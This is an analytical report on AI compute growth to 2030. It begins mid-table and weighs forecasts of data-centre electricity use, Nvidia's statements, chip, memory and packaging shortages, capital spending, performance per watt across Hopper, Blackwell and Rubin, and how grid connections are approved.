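| Gartner, June 2026 | World, power | 104 GW | 290 GW | 23% |
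| IEA, 2026 | World, energy | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 14% |
| S&P Global, June 2026 | US, capacity | Not given | More than double 2026 | 19% or more |

The 2026 forecasts from Gartner and the IEA differ by at least 250 TWh in 2030, an average draw of nearly 29 GW, mainly because of AI. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, while Gartner expects electricity use by AI servers to grow 2.7-fold by 2027. These categories differ because an AI server can be in an ordinary data centre. The growth figures for 2025 already differ too, with Gartner estimating an 84% increase for AI servers and the IEA a 50% increase for AI-focused data centres.

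The IEA also expects shortages of energy equipment and chips to hold back growth before 2030, and sees more room for surprises after that. Gartner's forecast also accounts for parts shortages and for delayed or cancelled projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*.

The IEA's forecast that electricity use will triple in five years works out at 1.25-fold growth a year. With chips becoming 1.4 times as efficient each year, that allows computing to grow about 1.75-fold a year. Gartner's 2026 release gives no 2030 figure for AI, but its forecast implies that AI's electricity use will rise about sixfold in five years if conventional servers' use keeps growing at 2% a year and each type of server takes a proportional share of the overhead. That would allow computing to double each year. On Epoch AI's trend, computing grows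 a little over 2.2-fold a year.

Total growth over five years would then be about 16-fold in the IEA's forecast, 32-fold in Gartner's and 56-fold in Epoch AI's, so even the lowest forecast is for substantial growth.

### Whether electricity is the limit

Gartner (2024) predicted that a lack of power would constrain 40% of existing AI data centres by 2027. In its 2026 release, Gartner states that power already constrains AI capacity and that the grid will be unable to meet the needs of future construction, but it does not estimate how much the grid could supply. By its own figures, the electricity use of AI servers grows by 84% in both 2025 and 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a severe constraint. A forecast that data centres will use 1,200 TWh in 2030 cannot by itself show a shortage, because that much electricity would have to be generated for them to use it.

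Long lead times are a better argument for the sceptics. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts data centre delays on a scale that runs to six years. The causes include gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. A company that learns in 2027 that it needs another gigawatt in 2028 may be unable to get it at any price.

But the same chart includes memory and advanced packaging. Nvidia updates its chip designs every year, but new factories to make the chips take much longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, compared with two to three for a very large power plant. Chips are therefore quicker to add than power plants only while existing chip factories have spare capacity.

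Optimists reply that AI companies can outbid other users of electricity, and chip rental prices support this claim. At $100 per megawatt-hour, an H100 and its share of the site's equipment use about 12 cents' worth of electricity an hour. In *Dylan Patel*, a podcast interview from March 2026, SemiAnalysis's founder Patel put the total cost of deploying an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years. AI developers were then signing contracts to rent H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. An owner renting at that price could pay twice as much for electricity and still keep most of the margin.

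Utilities have also supplied more power than analysts expected. According to S&P Global, US grids delivered 64.4 GW to large, leased and cryptocurrency-mining data centres in 2025, more than the 58 GW it had forecast in the middle of that year, though demand may have exceeded even the higher figure.

### Nvidia's changing account

Nvidia treats power as a serious constraint. Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026 that the company was tracking "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell around the world", according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*. A shell is a finished building without its computers.

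At the same conference, however, Huang said that supply had limited Nvidia's forecast of 70% revenue growth and that the company could otherwise grow much faster, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋：我们投1块拿回100块，这算循环融资？那多来点* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng. By his account, customers would have bought more chips if Nvidia had been able to make them.

In mid-October Huang said in a podcast interview that land, power, buildings and construction workers would be the biggest bottleneck in 2027. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) summarised the interview in *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？* (2026). One interviewer, the investor Brad Gerstner, cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that the world would add 43 GW of AI capacity in 2027. Gerstner's colleague Clark Tang cited figures circulating in the market that put announced demand for chips at about 50 GW, while the available land, power and buildings could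 take only 35 to 40 GW.

People have since attributed those last figures to Nvidia, but Huang neither supplied nor confirmed them in that account. He responded that a power shortage would help Nvidia, because a customer with a fixed number of megawatts would choose the chips that produce the most output per watt. That may well be true, but it also gives Nvidia a commercial reason to talk about scarce power, just as it has a reason to tell investors that only supply limits its sales.

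Nvidia's revenue can be used as a rough check on the 50 GW. Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion and $96.2 billion for the first two quarters of its current fiscal year. Adding $115.8 billion for the third quarter and the $130 billion forecast for the fourth gives about $424 billion for the year, and growth of 75% would bring the next year to about $740 billion. Huang said that the value of Nvidia's products in each gigawatt had risen from about $18 billion to more than $20 billion and then to more than $40 billion. At $40 billion per gigawatt, $740 billion would equip about 18 GW. If other chipmakers supplied half as much again, the total would be about 28 GW, which is less than 50 GW, and finished sites would lack chips.

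At $25 billion per gigawatt, the same revenue would equip nearly 30 GW, or about 44 GW including the other chipmakers, and chips would be ready before the sites to house them. The expected shortage of sites in 2027 therefore depends heavily on Nvidia's product mix and on how much of the announced demand factories can meet.

### Chips and memory

A shortage of processors, high-bandwidth memory or packaging can delay AI chips while finished parts from the other plants pile up.

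Memory is the clearest shortage of 2026. The IEA reports that high-bandwidth memory became scarce in the six months before its update and expects it to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. The shortage has spread beyond data centres to consumer electronics, whose makers buy from the same memory companies. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel* (2026), memory costs are significantly raising the prices of phones and personal computers.

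AI companies can get more memory by paying more than phone makers, an option they don't have with other constraints such as grid connections. But they can divert that supply only once, and consumers will buy fewer phones in the meantime.

Packaging is also a problem. Huang said in October that AI chips had grown so large, with so many pieces of silicon in each package, that organic substrates, the bases that connect the pieces, were hard to make precisely enough. He also said that packages warped because their materials expanded at different rates. Parts that carry signals as light were scarce too. 虎嗅网 reported that Huang expected Nvidia to have difficulty closing the gap between orders and deliveries over the next few years.

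Patel goes further and sees chipmaking as the main obstacle for the rest of the decade. According to LongPort, a brokerage that covered the March interview, Patel thought the semiconductor supply chain had longer lead times than power or data centres, and expected clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, to be the biggest obstacle in 2026 and 2027. Patel saw little difficulty in expanding the US power supply.

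Patel expects that by 2030 the limit will be the supply of machines from the Dutch company ASML that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. That supply would cap production at about 200 GW of AI chips a year. On Epoch AI's trend, the world would add less than 120 GW of AI capacity in 2030 and would not add more than 200 GW in a year until 2032. Patel's limit would matter before then only if the build-out went faster than that trend.

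The nearer danger, which Dean described, is that AI will use up the spare capacity of existing factories around 2028. A chipmaker can respond by adding equipment to a factory it already has. Epoch AI estimates that this takes about two years, because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver the machines and the chipmaker then has to install them and reduce its defect rate. A new factory ordered in 2026 would produce little before 2030.

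Nvidia responds that it has reserved what it needs. Huang told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026 (*Jensen Huang*) that the company's supply chain could support business on the scale of a trillion dollars over the next several years. According to Kerravala, Kress said in November that Nvidia's supply agreements ran through the end of the decade. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

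Such contracts can persuade suppliers to build, because they remove the risk that the customer will disappear. To the extent they only reserve existing capacity, they move chips from Google or AMD to Nvidia without adding to the world's total. The published figures do not separate the two effects.

### Capital

The IEA puts the capital spending of the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion. Five of these companies together now invest more than the world does in oil and gas production. In March SemiAnalysis forecast that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would spend about $600 billion, and Patel put spending across the whole supply chain at around $1 trillion.

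Not all of this spending buys computing for 2026. Patel estimated that the US would add about 20 GW during the year, far less than one might infer from the total. Much of Google's $180 billion was going into buildings for 2027, deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, and down payments on power contracts. A company that slowed its spending tomorrow would therefore keep receiving new capacity for a while, and growth in the stock of chips would slow only later.

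Profits alone no longer fund data centre investment, as Epoch AI's cash-flow forecast implied. The IEA considers the investment too large for company balance sheets, which leaves it exposed to changes in sentiment in the capital markets. In late 2025 investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for the computing it had ordered, and the shares of two of its suppliers, Oracle and CoreWeave, fell. Patel recalls that for about four months suppliers refused to sign further deals with OpenAI. They were willing again after it announced that it had raised $110 billion.

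Anthropic, by contrast, deliberately ordered less computing than it might need because it feared bankruptcy if revenue disappointed. Revenue then rose much faster than planned, and according to Patel, Anthropic turned to providers it would earlier have avoided and paid more for capacity at short notice. Its experience gives developers a reason to order early, though OpenAI's is a reason for caution.

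#### The argument for a slowdown after 2028

The best-known argument that spending cannot keep multiplying is Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), which compares the largest training systems of successive years. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov expected Stargate's Abilene site to cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, with roughly eleven times the computing speed. That means costs were rising about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought barely plausible. By 2030 it would cost $770 billion, and Nesov thought investors would refuse to pay that unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

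Nesov calculates that the computing power of these systems grew 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. Cheaper computing contributed only about 1.4-fold of this, and larger budgets contributed the rest. Once budgets stop growing, computing power will grow only about 1.4-fold a year. It would then take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold growth that Nesov projects for 2022 to 2028.

The first part of the projection has held up well. New Carlisle's capital cost of about $35 billion is somewhat above Nesov's range for 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At that rate, Microsoft's Fairwater site, planned for more than twice that power in 2028, would cost about $115 billion to $135 billion. The system Nesov thought barely plausible is under construction.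 The 2030 figure of $770 billion for one system still looks formidable, since it would exceed what the five largest companies together are likely to invest in 2026.

Nesov's estimate of 1.4-fold annual growth is probably too low for the years after the slowdown. A commenter in the *Slowdown After 2028* discussion objected that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink once customers stopped raising their budgets, so each dollar would buy more computing. Nesov replied that removing every avoidable margin would save less than three of the 22 years, but accepted that investment might still rise by 10% a year. Combined with the 1.4-fold gain from cheaper computing, that gives annual growth of about 1.55-fold. The commenter reached nearly the same figure by multiplying 1.3-fold growth in chip production by a 1.2-fold improvement in the chips.

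Another participant thought even this might be too optimistic. Chipmakers fund research from chip sales, so if sales stop growing, chips may also improve more slowly.

#### Longer waits between investments

Epoch AI's article on lead times reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that investors run out of money. It argues that investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, then wait until the resulting models are on sale before deciding on the next, because the returns on a thousandfold expansion are too uncertain for anyone to fund it all at once. Each step also takes longer than the last. A developer can rent a few thousand chips immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months, but a data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years, and an expansion that requires new chip factories takes four to five.

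Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion of computing in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

Most of Epoch AI's five-year delay comes from assuming that investors finish one step before paying for the next, so the waits add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold steps, which would lengthen the lead time itself by under two years. Google's deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 show that companies already overlap the steps, at least for items with long lead times. Epoch AI concedes that projects can also go faster than usual. Musk's company built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI still expects longer waits to slow the growth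 of computing.

#### Whether revenue can keep up

Optimists accept that spending must eventually follow revenue, but reply that revenue is growing quickly. The IEA reports that the major model providers had five times as much revenue as a year earlier. In the October interview, Gerstner estimated that AI developers would earn about $200 billion in 2026 and would need $400 billion in 2027 and $800 billion in 2028 to justify the industry's spending. Doubling each year would be much slower than recent growth, but high growth rates are harder to sustain as revenue rises, and the second doubling would require customers to spend $400 billion more in 2028 than in 2027.

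Huang replied that the leading AI developers account for only 25% to 30% of the computing Nvidia supplies. About a third goes to scientific computing, data processing and older kinds of machine learning, which he said would grow by 30% to 40% a year even if no AI laboratories existed. Another third goes to start-ups and smaller cloud companies. If this breakdown is right, the failure of one laboratory would hurt Nvidia but not end the build-out. But Nvidia does not report sales in these categories, and a market growing by 35% a year cannot by itself sustain company-wide growth of 75%.

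Huang's longer-term forecast also implies a slowdown. According to 凤凰网, Huang said at the September conference that he expected the market for AI infrastructure to reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion in 2030. If it is about $1 trillion in 2026, as Patel's estimate suggests, spending would grow by 32% to 41% a year. With computing getting cheaper by a factor of 1.4 a year, the capacity added each year would grow 1.8-fold to 2-fold annually. Even the top of that range is below the annual growth of about 2.5-fold that Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

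### The weakest link

Economists and engineers often describe the build-out as a chain, because a computer needs chips, memory, network connections and power, and more of one is no use without the others. In an online calculator from a Stanford University course, total supply grows only as fast as the slowest input. The default settings have chip production growing by 45% a year, network bandwidth by 35%, memory bandwidth by 28% and energy by 15%, so energy limits the growth of total supply to 15%.

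The course describes the calculator as a teaching toy, and its result shows how easily the rule can mislead. The calculator measures chip production in operations per second, which already includes improvements in the chips, but it measures energy in watts, which does not. If chips do 1.4 times as much work per joule each year, 15% more power supports 61% more computing. Chip production, growing at 45%, would then be a tighter limit than energy.

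There is also a difference between growing slowly and running out. An input with plenty of slack can grow slowly for years before anyone notices. The binding input is the one with the lowest level relative to what the others require:

**capacity added = the smallest of: chips delivered, chips that new sites can power, chips that buyers can pay for**

Suppose Tang's figures for 2027 were correct and factories delivered 50 GW of chips, with sites for only 40 GW. Another 10 GW of sites would add 25% to the year's new capacity, but any sites beyond that would add nothing because the chips would have run out. Sceptics can therefore accept all the optimists' examples of shortages overcome and still expect a slowdown, since overcoming each shortage brings the next limit closer.

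The rule is too strict in one respect, because buyers can often replace a scarce input with more of another. If power is short, they can buy chips that use less of it, and if the newest chips are short, they can keep old ones longer. These substitutions cost money, so a shortage usually raises costs before it limits capacity.

Companies also try to make their inputs arrive together, because idle equipment is expensive. Huang puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $50 billion to $60 billion, of which $15 billion to $17 billion pays for land, power and the building, and most of the rest for computing and networking equipment. Spread over five years, the equipment costs $7 billion or more a year, and it loses value even in storage as better chips come out. Builders therefore order fewer chips when they expect sites to be late, and postpone sites when they expect chips to be late. When this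 planning works, several inputs run short at about the same time, and adding more of any one of them helps only a little. This is roughly the situation in late 2026, when Huang describes almost everything in Nvidia's supply chain as scarce.

### Idle chips and empty buildings

The most direct way to identify the scarce input would be to check which inputs are idle. Warehouses full of chips would show a shortage of sites, while finished buildings with working power connections but no computers would show a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's count of delivered chips cannot be used to tell these cases apart.

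Missed deadlines are evidence of a shortage of sites. Patel reported in March that cloud companies had already sold all the Blackwell capacity due to start up that quarter, and that some were delivering less than they had promised because their data centres were late. Companies with delays included Oracle, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Patel. Tom's Hardware reports that local opponents blocked more than 75 US projects worth $130 billion in the first months of 2026. If that figure includes the computers, the projects would have totalled about 2 or 3 GW, a small loss compared with the 20 GW that Patel expected the US to add.

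H100 rents, however, suggest a shortage. Patel estimates that if companies could buy as many new chips as they wanted, competition from Blackwell would push the rent of an H100 down to about $1 an hour in 2026, and competition from Rubin would push it to about $0.70 in 2027. Instead, AI developers were signing two- or three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. High rents alone show only that finished computing is scarce, because the customer is paying for both a chip and a powered place to put it. The length of the contracts is more informative.

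A Rubin chip does several times as much work per watt as an H100, so an owner with Rubin chips but no spare power to run them would want to take power back from H100s as soon as possible. Owners instead committed that power to H100s until 2028 or 2029, which suggests they expected new chips to be harder to get than power. Some may have lacked the liquid cooling that newer racks require, so this evidence is not conclusive.

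The largest cloud companies started using Vera Rubin in about a month, which also suggests that they have few chips waiting for sites. But the first racks of a new generation probably go to the best-prepared buildings, and a smaller company may be waiting much longer.

On balance, chips and memory were the tighter limit in 2026, while late data centres held back particular companies. If Huang is right that sites will become the main bottleneck in 2027, the one-month gap between delivery and production should lengthen, and owners should begin to switch off H100s that still work.

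## The case that each megawatt can do more computing

If sites become the main bottleneck in 2027, as Huang expects, an owner who cannot get more power can still get more computing by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Nvidia builds much of its sales argument on this. Its *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* treats a data centre's power supply as fixed and argues that the number of tokens produced with that power determines the centre's revenue. On this view, a forecast based only on gigawatts will miss much of the growth in computing.

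Newer chips do more computing per watt, but estimates of how much more vary widely. In an article that calls performance per watt "a metric that can't be gamed", Nvidia puts the advantage of the GB300, the later version of Blackwell, over Hopper, the H100's generation, at up to 10, 20 or 25 times, depending on which AI model the chips are serving. At rated chip power, a GB300 performs only 1.3 times as many FP8 operations per joule as an H100, or 3.8 times as many if the GB300 switches to FP4.

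### Where the gains come from

The oldest source of efficiency is smaller transistors. Each time a circuit switches, it uses energy in proportion to its capacitance (the charge it moves for each volt) and to the square of the voltage. Shrinking the transistors lowers the capacitance and sometimes allows a lower voltage.

TSMC makes Rubin with its N3P process, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, and the chip has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell. But it may draw 1.9 times as much power as the first Blackwell version, the GB200. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* relays an unofficial report that Nvidia raised Rubin's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts to keep it well ahead of a rival AMD chip. Power per transistor would be about 7% lower than the GB200's at 1.8 kilowatts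 but almost a fifth higher at 2.3 kilowatts, because running a chip faster usually takes a higher voltage. Chipmakers can keep shrinking transistors after Rubin, but the gains are modest, and a manufacturer can use them to make chips faster instead of saving power.

Lower precision has contributed more. The size of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so a smaller format saves energy on every operation. Epoch AI found that GPUs' raw operations per second had risen by only about 20% a year. Smaller formats and tensor cores, circuits built to multiply whole blocks of numbers, added further gains.

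According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the GB300 is 50% faster than the GB200 in FP4 but no faster in FP8 or 16-bit arithmetic, while its rated power is 1,400 watts, up from 1,200. For work that needs FP8, the newer chip therefore delivers a seventh less peak computing per joule.

Halving the 4-bit format again would leave two bits, enough for only four different values, so smaller formats can do little more to make arithmetic more efficient. They can still save a little more storage. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes a Rubin feature that stores each of a model's weights as a 3-bit index to one of eight values in a small table shared by 512 weights. The chip then multiplies in FP8. For Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, this would cut the weights from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090. The feature reduces memory use and data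 traffic, but the multiplications take as much computation as before.

Rubin can also skip some arithmetic by keeping two of every four intermediate values and treating the others as zero. Nvidia marks Rubin's 50-petaFLOPS inference speed as "sparse", meaning the figure includes operations the chip skips. Ibarra and colleagues note that Nvidia has published no data on how much this skipping reduces accuracy, and that the first Rubin benchmarks do not appear to use it. Even if it works well, it is another gain that designers can repeat only a few times, because skipping most of a calculation eventually produces wrong answers.

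Faster memory and links help because a chip draws power while it waits for data. Nvidia's product page lists 19.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for Rubin, down from the 22 in its earlier description but still 2.4 times Blackwell's 8. Bandwidth can keep improving, since SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* puts the usual gain at two- to threefold per chip generation. But the delay before the first data arrives has not improved, and it matters most when a chip is serving a few users very quickly.

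The last source of gains is specialisation. Operators can assign prefill and decode to separate groups of chips and tune each group for its own work. The Groq racks take this further, and Nvidia projects that adding them to Vera Rubin will raise throughput per megawatt to as much as 35 times Blackwell's for the largest models. Engineers can find new ways to divide the work after Rubin, but each gives only a one-time gain. Specialisation is also risky because a chip built around today's models may be poorly suited to the next ones.

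### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin in the same format

Comparing the generations fairly requires one number format, dense speeds and the power of the whole server or rack. Nvidia lists 720 petaFLOPS of FP8 for a GB200 rack, but this is a sparse speed, twice the dense one. Rubin's dense 1,260 petaFLOPS is 3.5 times the GB200 rack's dense speed, but only 1.75 times the listed figure.

The H100 and GB200 speeds in the table come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, and the Rubin speeds come from Nvidia. Power per GPU is the maximum draw of an H100 server divided by its eight GPUs, or the draw of a Blackwell or Vera Rubin rack divided by its 72 GPUs. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood puts the Blackwell rack at 120 kilowatts. Hashrate Index gives two settings for the Rubin rack, about 190 and 230 kilowatts. The table uses 230 because the peak speeds presumably require the higher setting.

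| | H100 | GB200 (Blackwell) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per GPU, with its share of the server or rack | 1.28 kW | 1.67 kW | 3.19 kW |
| 16-bit operations per joule | 0.78 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 1.25 trillion |
| FP8 operations per joule | 1.55 trillion | 3.0 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| FP4 operations per joule, dense | Not supported | 6.0 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Data read from memory per joule | 2.6 GB | 4.8 GB | 6.0 GB |

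Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or one per 2.5 kilowatts, if the operator uses Nvidia's MaxLPS power-management software. Nvidia also says MaxLPS lets a site fit 40% more GPUs. Without that gain, each GPU would need 3.5 kilowatts of site power, which agrees well with a 230-kilowatt rack and a PUE of about 1.1.

From the H100 to Rubin, FP8 computation per joule rose 3.5-fold in four years, or 37% a year. It nearly doubled with Blackwell and rose another 1.8-fold with Rubin. In 16-bit arithmetic, computation per joule rose only 1.6-fold over the same period, or 13% a year, and it fell from Blackwell to Rubin. Nvidia used Rubin's extra transistors and power mainly for lower-precision formats. Moving from FP8 on the H100 to dense FP4 on Rubin raises computation per joule sevenfold.

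Part of the FP8 gain also came from outside the chip. GPUs account for 55% of an H100 server's maximum power, compared with 72% in both of the newer racks. This change alone made the H100's successors about 1.3 times as efficient, but all of it came between Hopper and Blackwell. A rack whose other parts used no power would still be only 1.4 times as efficient as Rubin's.

These results only partly fit the most widely used estimate of efficiency growth. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled every two years. It compared the best of them in 16-bit arithmetic, where the H100 reached 1.4 trillion operations per joule used by the chip and Meta's MTIA chip reached 2.1 trillion. At 2.3 kilowatts, Rubin reaches 1.7 trillion. Nvidia's chips still follow the 40% trend fairly well in FP8, but not in the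 16-bit format Epoch AI used.

The rate at which computing per megawatt improves may hold for a few more years. Moving the remaining FP8 work to FP4 will double its peak operations per joule, and if the move takes four years, it will add 19% a year. If everything else contributes 13% to 20% a year, the total would be 34% to 43%. After that, another source of improvement would have to replace the shift to smaller formats.

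### What Rubin delivers in service

A chip serving users spends much of its time waiting for data, so a new rack that shortens the wait can increase actual speed by more than it increases peak speed.

The cloud company CoreWeave published early Rubin measurements in July 2026. Running the open model DeepSeek R1, its Vera Rubin rack produced up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack at the same speed for each user. Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that the GB200 result dated from 2025, when the software for that machine was still immature. They compared Rubin with a GB300 running July 2026 software. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 when each user received up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as many at 200.

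The advantage depends on speed because of how a GPU produces tokens. At each step it reads the model's weights from memory, and that one read serves every user in the current batch. To serve each user faster, the operator has to make the batch smaller, so each read serves fewer users. At some speed the older machine can serve hardly anyone, and the newer one's relative advantage becomes very large. At 300 tokens a second, Rubin led the GB300 by a factor of 5.4, but Ibarra and colleagues attribute the jump to the GB300 being at the very end of its range.

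CoreWeave tested a pre-production rack with short conversations and an old model. All three conditions probably made Rubin perform worse than it eventually will, since its larger and faster memory should help most with long conversations and very large models.

Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, published in August, reports a much greater gain over the GB300 on such work. The company used AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding-agent sessions, whose context can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Nvidia's technical account shows that the thirtyfold figure applies to one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 160 tokens a second per user. Nvidia ran the test itself and published the result before SemiAnalysis reviewed it.

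On the same benchmark and model, Nvidia says the GB300 produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. The two figures can't be meaningfully multiplied to give Rubin a 450-fold efficiency gain over Hopper, because they probably come from different speeds, each favourable to the newer machine. For planning a data centre's power supply, the two- to fourfold gain at ordinary speeds is a safer guide than any of the "up to" figures.

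Software also improves the older machines. According to The Decoder, Nvidia says software alone doubled its throughput on the same hardware in a round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Nvidia also says performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 rose up to fivefold in one month. Gains like that come soon after a model's release, while engineers are still removing obvious waste, and are unlikely to recur every month.

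### How much more power growth would need

The division that *Scaling Intelligence* applied to a single training run also works for the world's whole stock of chips, without the allowance for longer runs. Dean forecasts that this stock will grow 2.25-fold a year. If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, power must grow by 2.25 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.6-fold, a year. Better chips would therefore greatly reduce the power needed, but power would still have to grow 6.7-fold over four years, compared with almost 26-fold without any gain in efficiency.

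More recent estimates of growth are higher. Epoch AI estimates that new installations in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024, close to the 2.5-fold yearly pace it has measured since 2024. If additions continue at that pace, the stock will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too, so that rate is a better basis for a four-year projection than the stock's tripling in 2025. The table shows how much power would grow over four years if efficiency improved more slowly or more quickly than the trend.

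| Yearly growth of chip stock | Efficiency 1.2-fold a year | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold | 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | 12-fold | 6.7-fold | 3.9-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 19-fold | 10-fold | 6.0-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 3-fold | 39-fold | 21-fold | 12-fold | 5.1-fold |

AI capacity was 30 GW at the end of 2025. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency grows 1.4-fold, capacity will reach about 300 GW at the end of 2029. If efficiency instead grows 1.6-fold a year, roughly the rate from the H100 in FP8 to Rubin in FP4, capacity will reach about 180 GW. Power will stay level only if efficiency grows as fast as the stock of computing, and no comparison of peak speeds in a single format shows efficiency growing nearly that fast.

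An owner with a fixed power supply can still get more computing from newer GPUs. A hundred megawatts of IT power can run 78,000 H100s or 31,000 Rubin GPUs, and the Rubins' combined peak FP8 speed is 3.5 times as high. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* puts the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.17 an hour for the largest cloud companies. Ibarra and colleagues estimate $3.57 for a Rubin. At those rates, the site would cost about a fifth more per hour with Rubins. Replacing existing H100s would add more than that to the owner's costs, because the owner has already paid for them and saves little by turning them off.

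This kind of replacement can't support the industry's growth for long. If computing per megawatt grows 1.4-fold a year, a site with constant power would have almost four times its original computing capacity after four years, provided its owner replaced every chip. A stock of computing capacity growing 2.5-fold a year would be 39 times as large by then.

### Training gains less than serving

Nvidia claims its largest gains for serving, and its projections show a much smaller gain for training. The company expects Vera Rubin to train its 10-trillion-parameter reference model in one month with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell would need. Each Rubin GPU needs 1.9 times as much rack power, so the run would use a little under half as much power. That is a 2.1-fold gain per watt, compared with the tenfold gain that Nvidia advertises for serving.

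Training improves less because it was already more efficient. The training text is available in advance, so developers can process it in huge batches that keep the arithmetic circuits busy. The circuits spend less time waiting for data, so faster memory helps less. The sparse speed also doesn't apply to training.

Training and serving differ less in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. The model must generate its own answers, as it does when serving users. As developers spend more of their computing on this stage, more of the serving gains will carry over to training. Forecasts of the power needed for a large conventional training run should still assume a yearly gain closer to 1.4-fold than to Nvidia's serving figures.

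### Cheaper models and rising demand

Models have also become more efficient, so the same task takes fewer operations. Epoch AI reports that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall may not reflect efficiency, because a company can also cut prices by accepting a smaller margin. In *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, Gundlach, Lynch and Mertens tried to isolate technical progress by looking separately at models with open licences, which any hosting company can offer. The prices of these models fell significantly less.

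Even the slower declines mean that a fixed stock of chips can do more. In its 2026 analysis *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing to push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper models. It expects those models to match today's best ones quickly, so users would not have to accept worse answers than they get now.

These efficiency gains may not reduce demand for electricity. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. The same could happen with AI. When computation per joule doubles, electricity use falls only if customers use less than twice as much computation.

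Epoch AI finds that demand for computing has so far grown faster than efficiency, which improves by 40% a year. It estimates that OpenAI tripled its data centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold each year. Nvidia cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that AI agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. A customer who switched from chatting to using agents, with the same number of requests, could more than use up a tenfold gain in serving efficiency.

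These figures show that demand has grown faster than efficiency, but not that efficiency caused the growth. Better models and abundant investment would have raised demand anyway, and the figures do not separate their effect from the effect of cheaper computing.

The distinction hardly matters at a site that cannot get more power, since its owner will turn any gain in efficiency into more computing. Elsewhere, more efficient chips make each additional megawatt more valuable. An owner who can earn twice as much from a megawatt can pay more for a grid connection or a gas turbine, so Nvidia's gains in output per watt may well increase competition for power.

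## How much electricity can reach data centres by 2030

Paying more for electricity helps a data centre owner only if a power plant has spare output, lines and transformers can carry it to the site, and the site has permission to connect. Different organisations usually provide the generation, the grid equipment and the permission, on different timetables, so a finished data centre can still wait for power in a region that has plenty of it.

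Much of the public evidence comes from two US grids. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the Texas grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates PJM and interstate transmission but has little authority over ERCOT, whose grid lies within one state.

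### From application to first power

A developer first asks the local utility for a number of megawatts by a certain date. Engineers add the site to a computer model of the network and simulate the network's busiest hours, taking out one line or power plant at a time to see whether the rest can handle the load. If they find an overload, the utility designs an upgrade, such as a bigger transformer or a new line. The developer then signs a contract and puts up money. While the utility builds the upgrades, a substation is built to lower the transmission voltage to a level the site can use. In the final step, known as energisation, the operator tests the equipment and lets the site draw power, often in stages.

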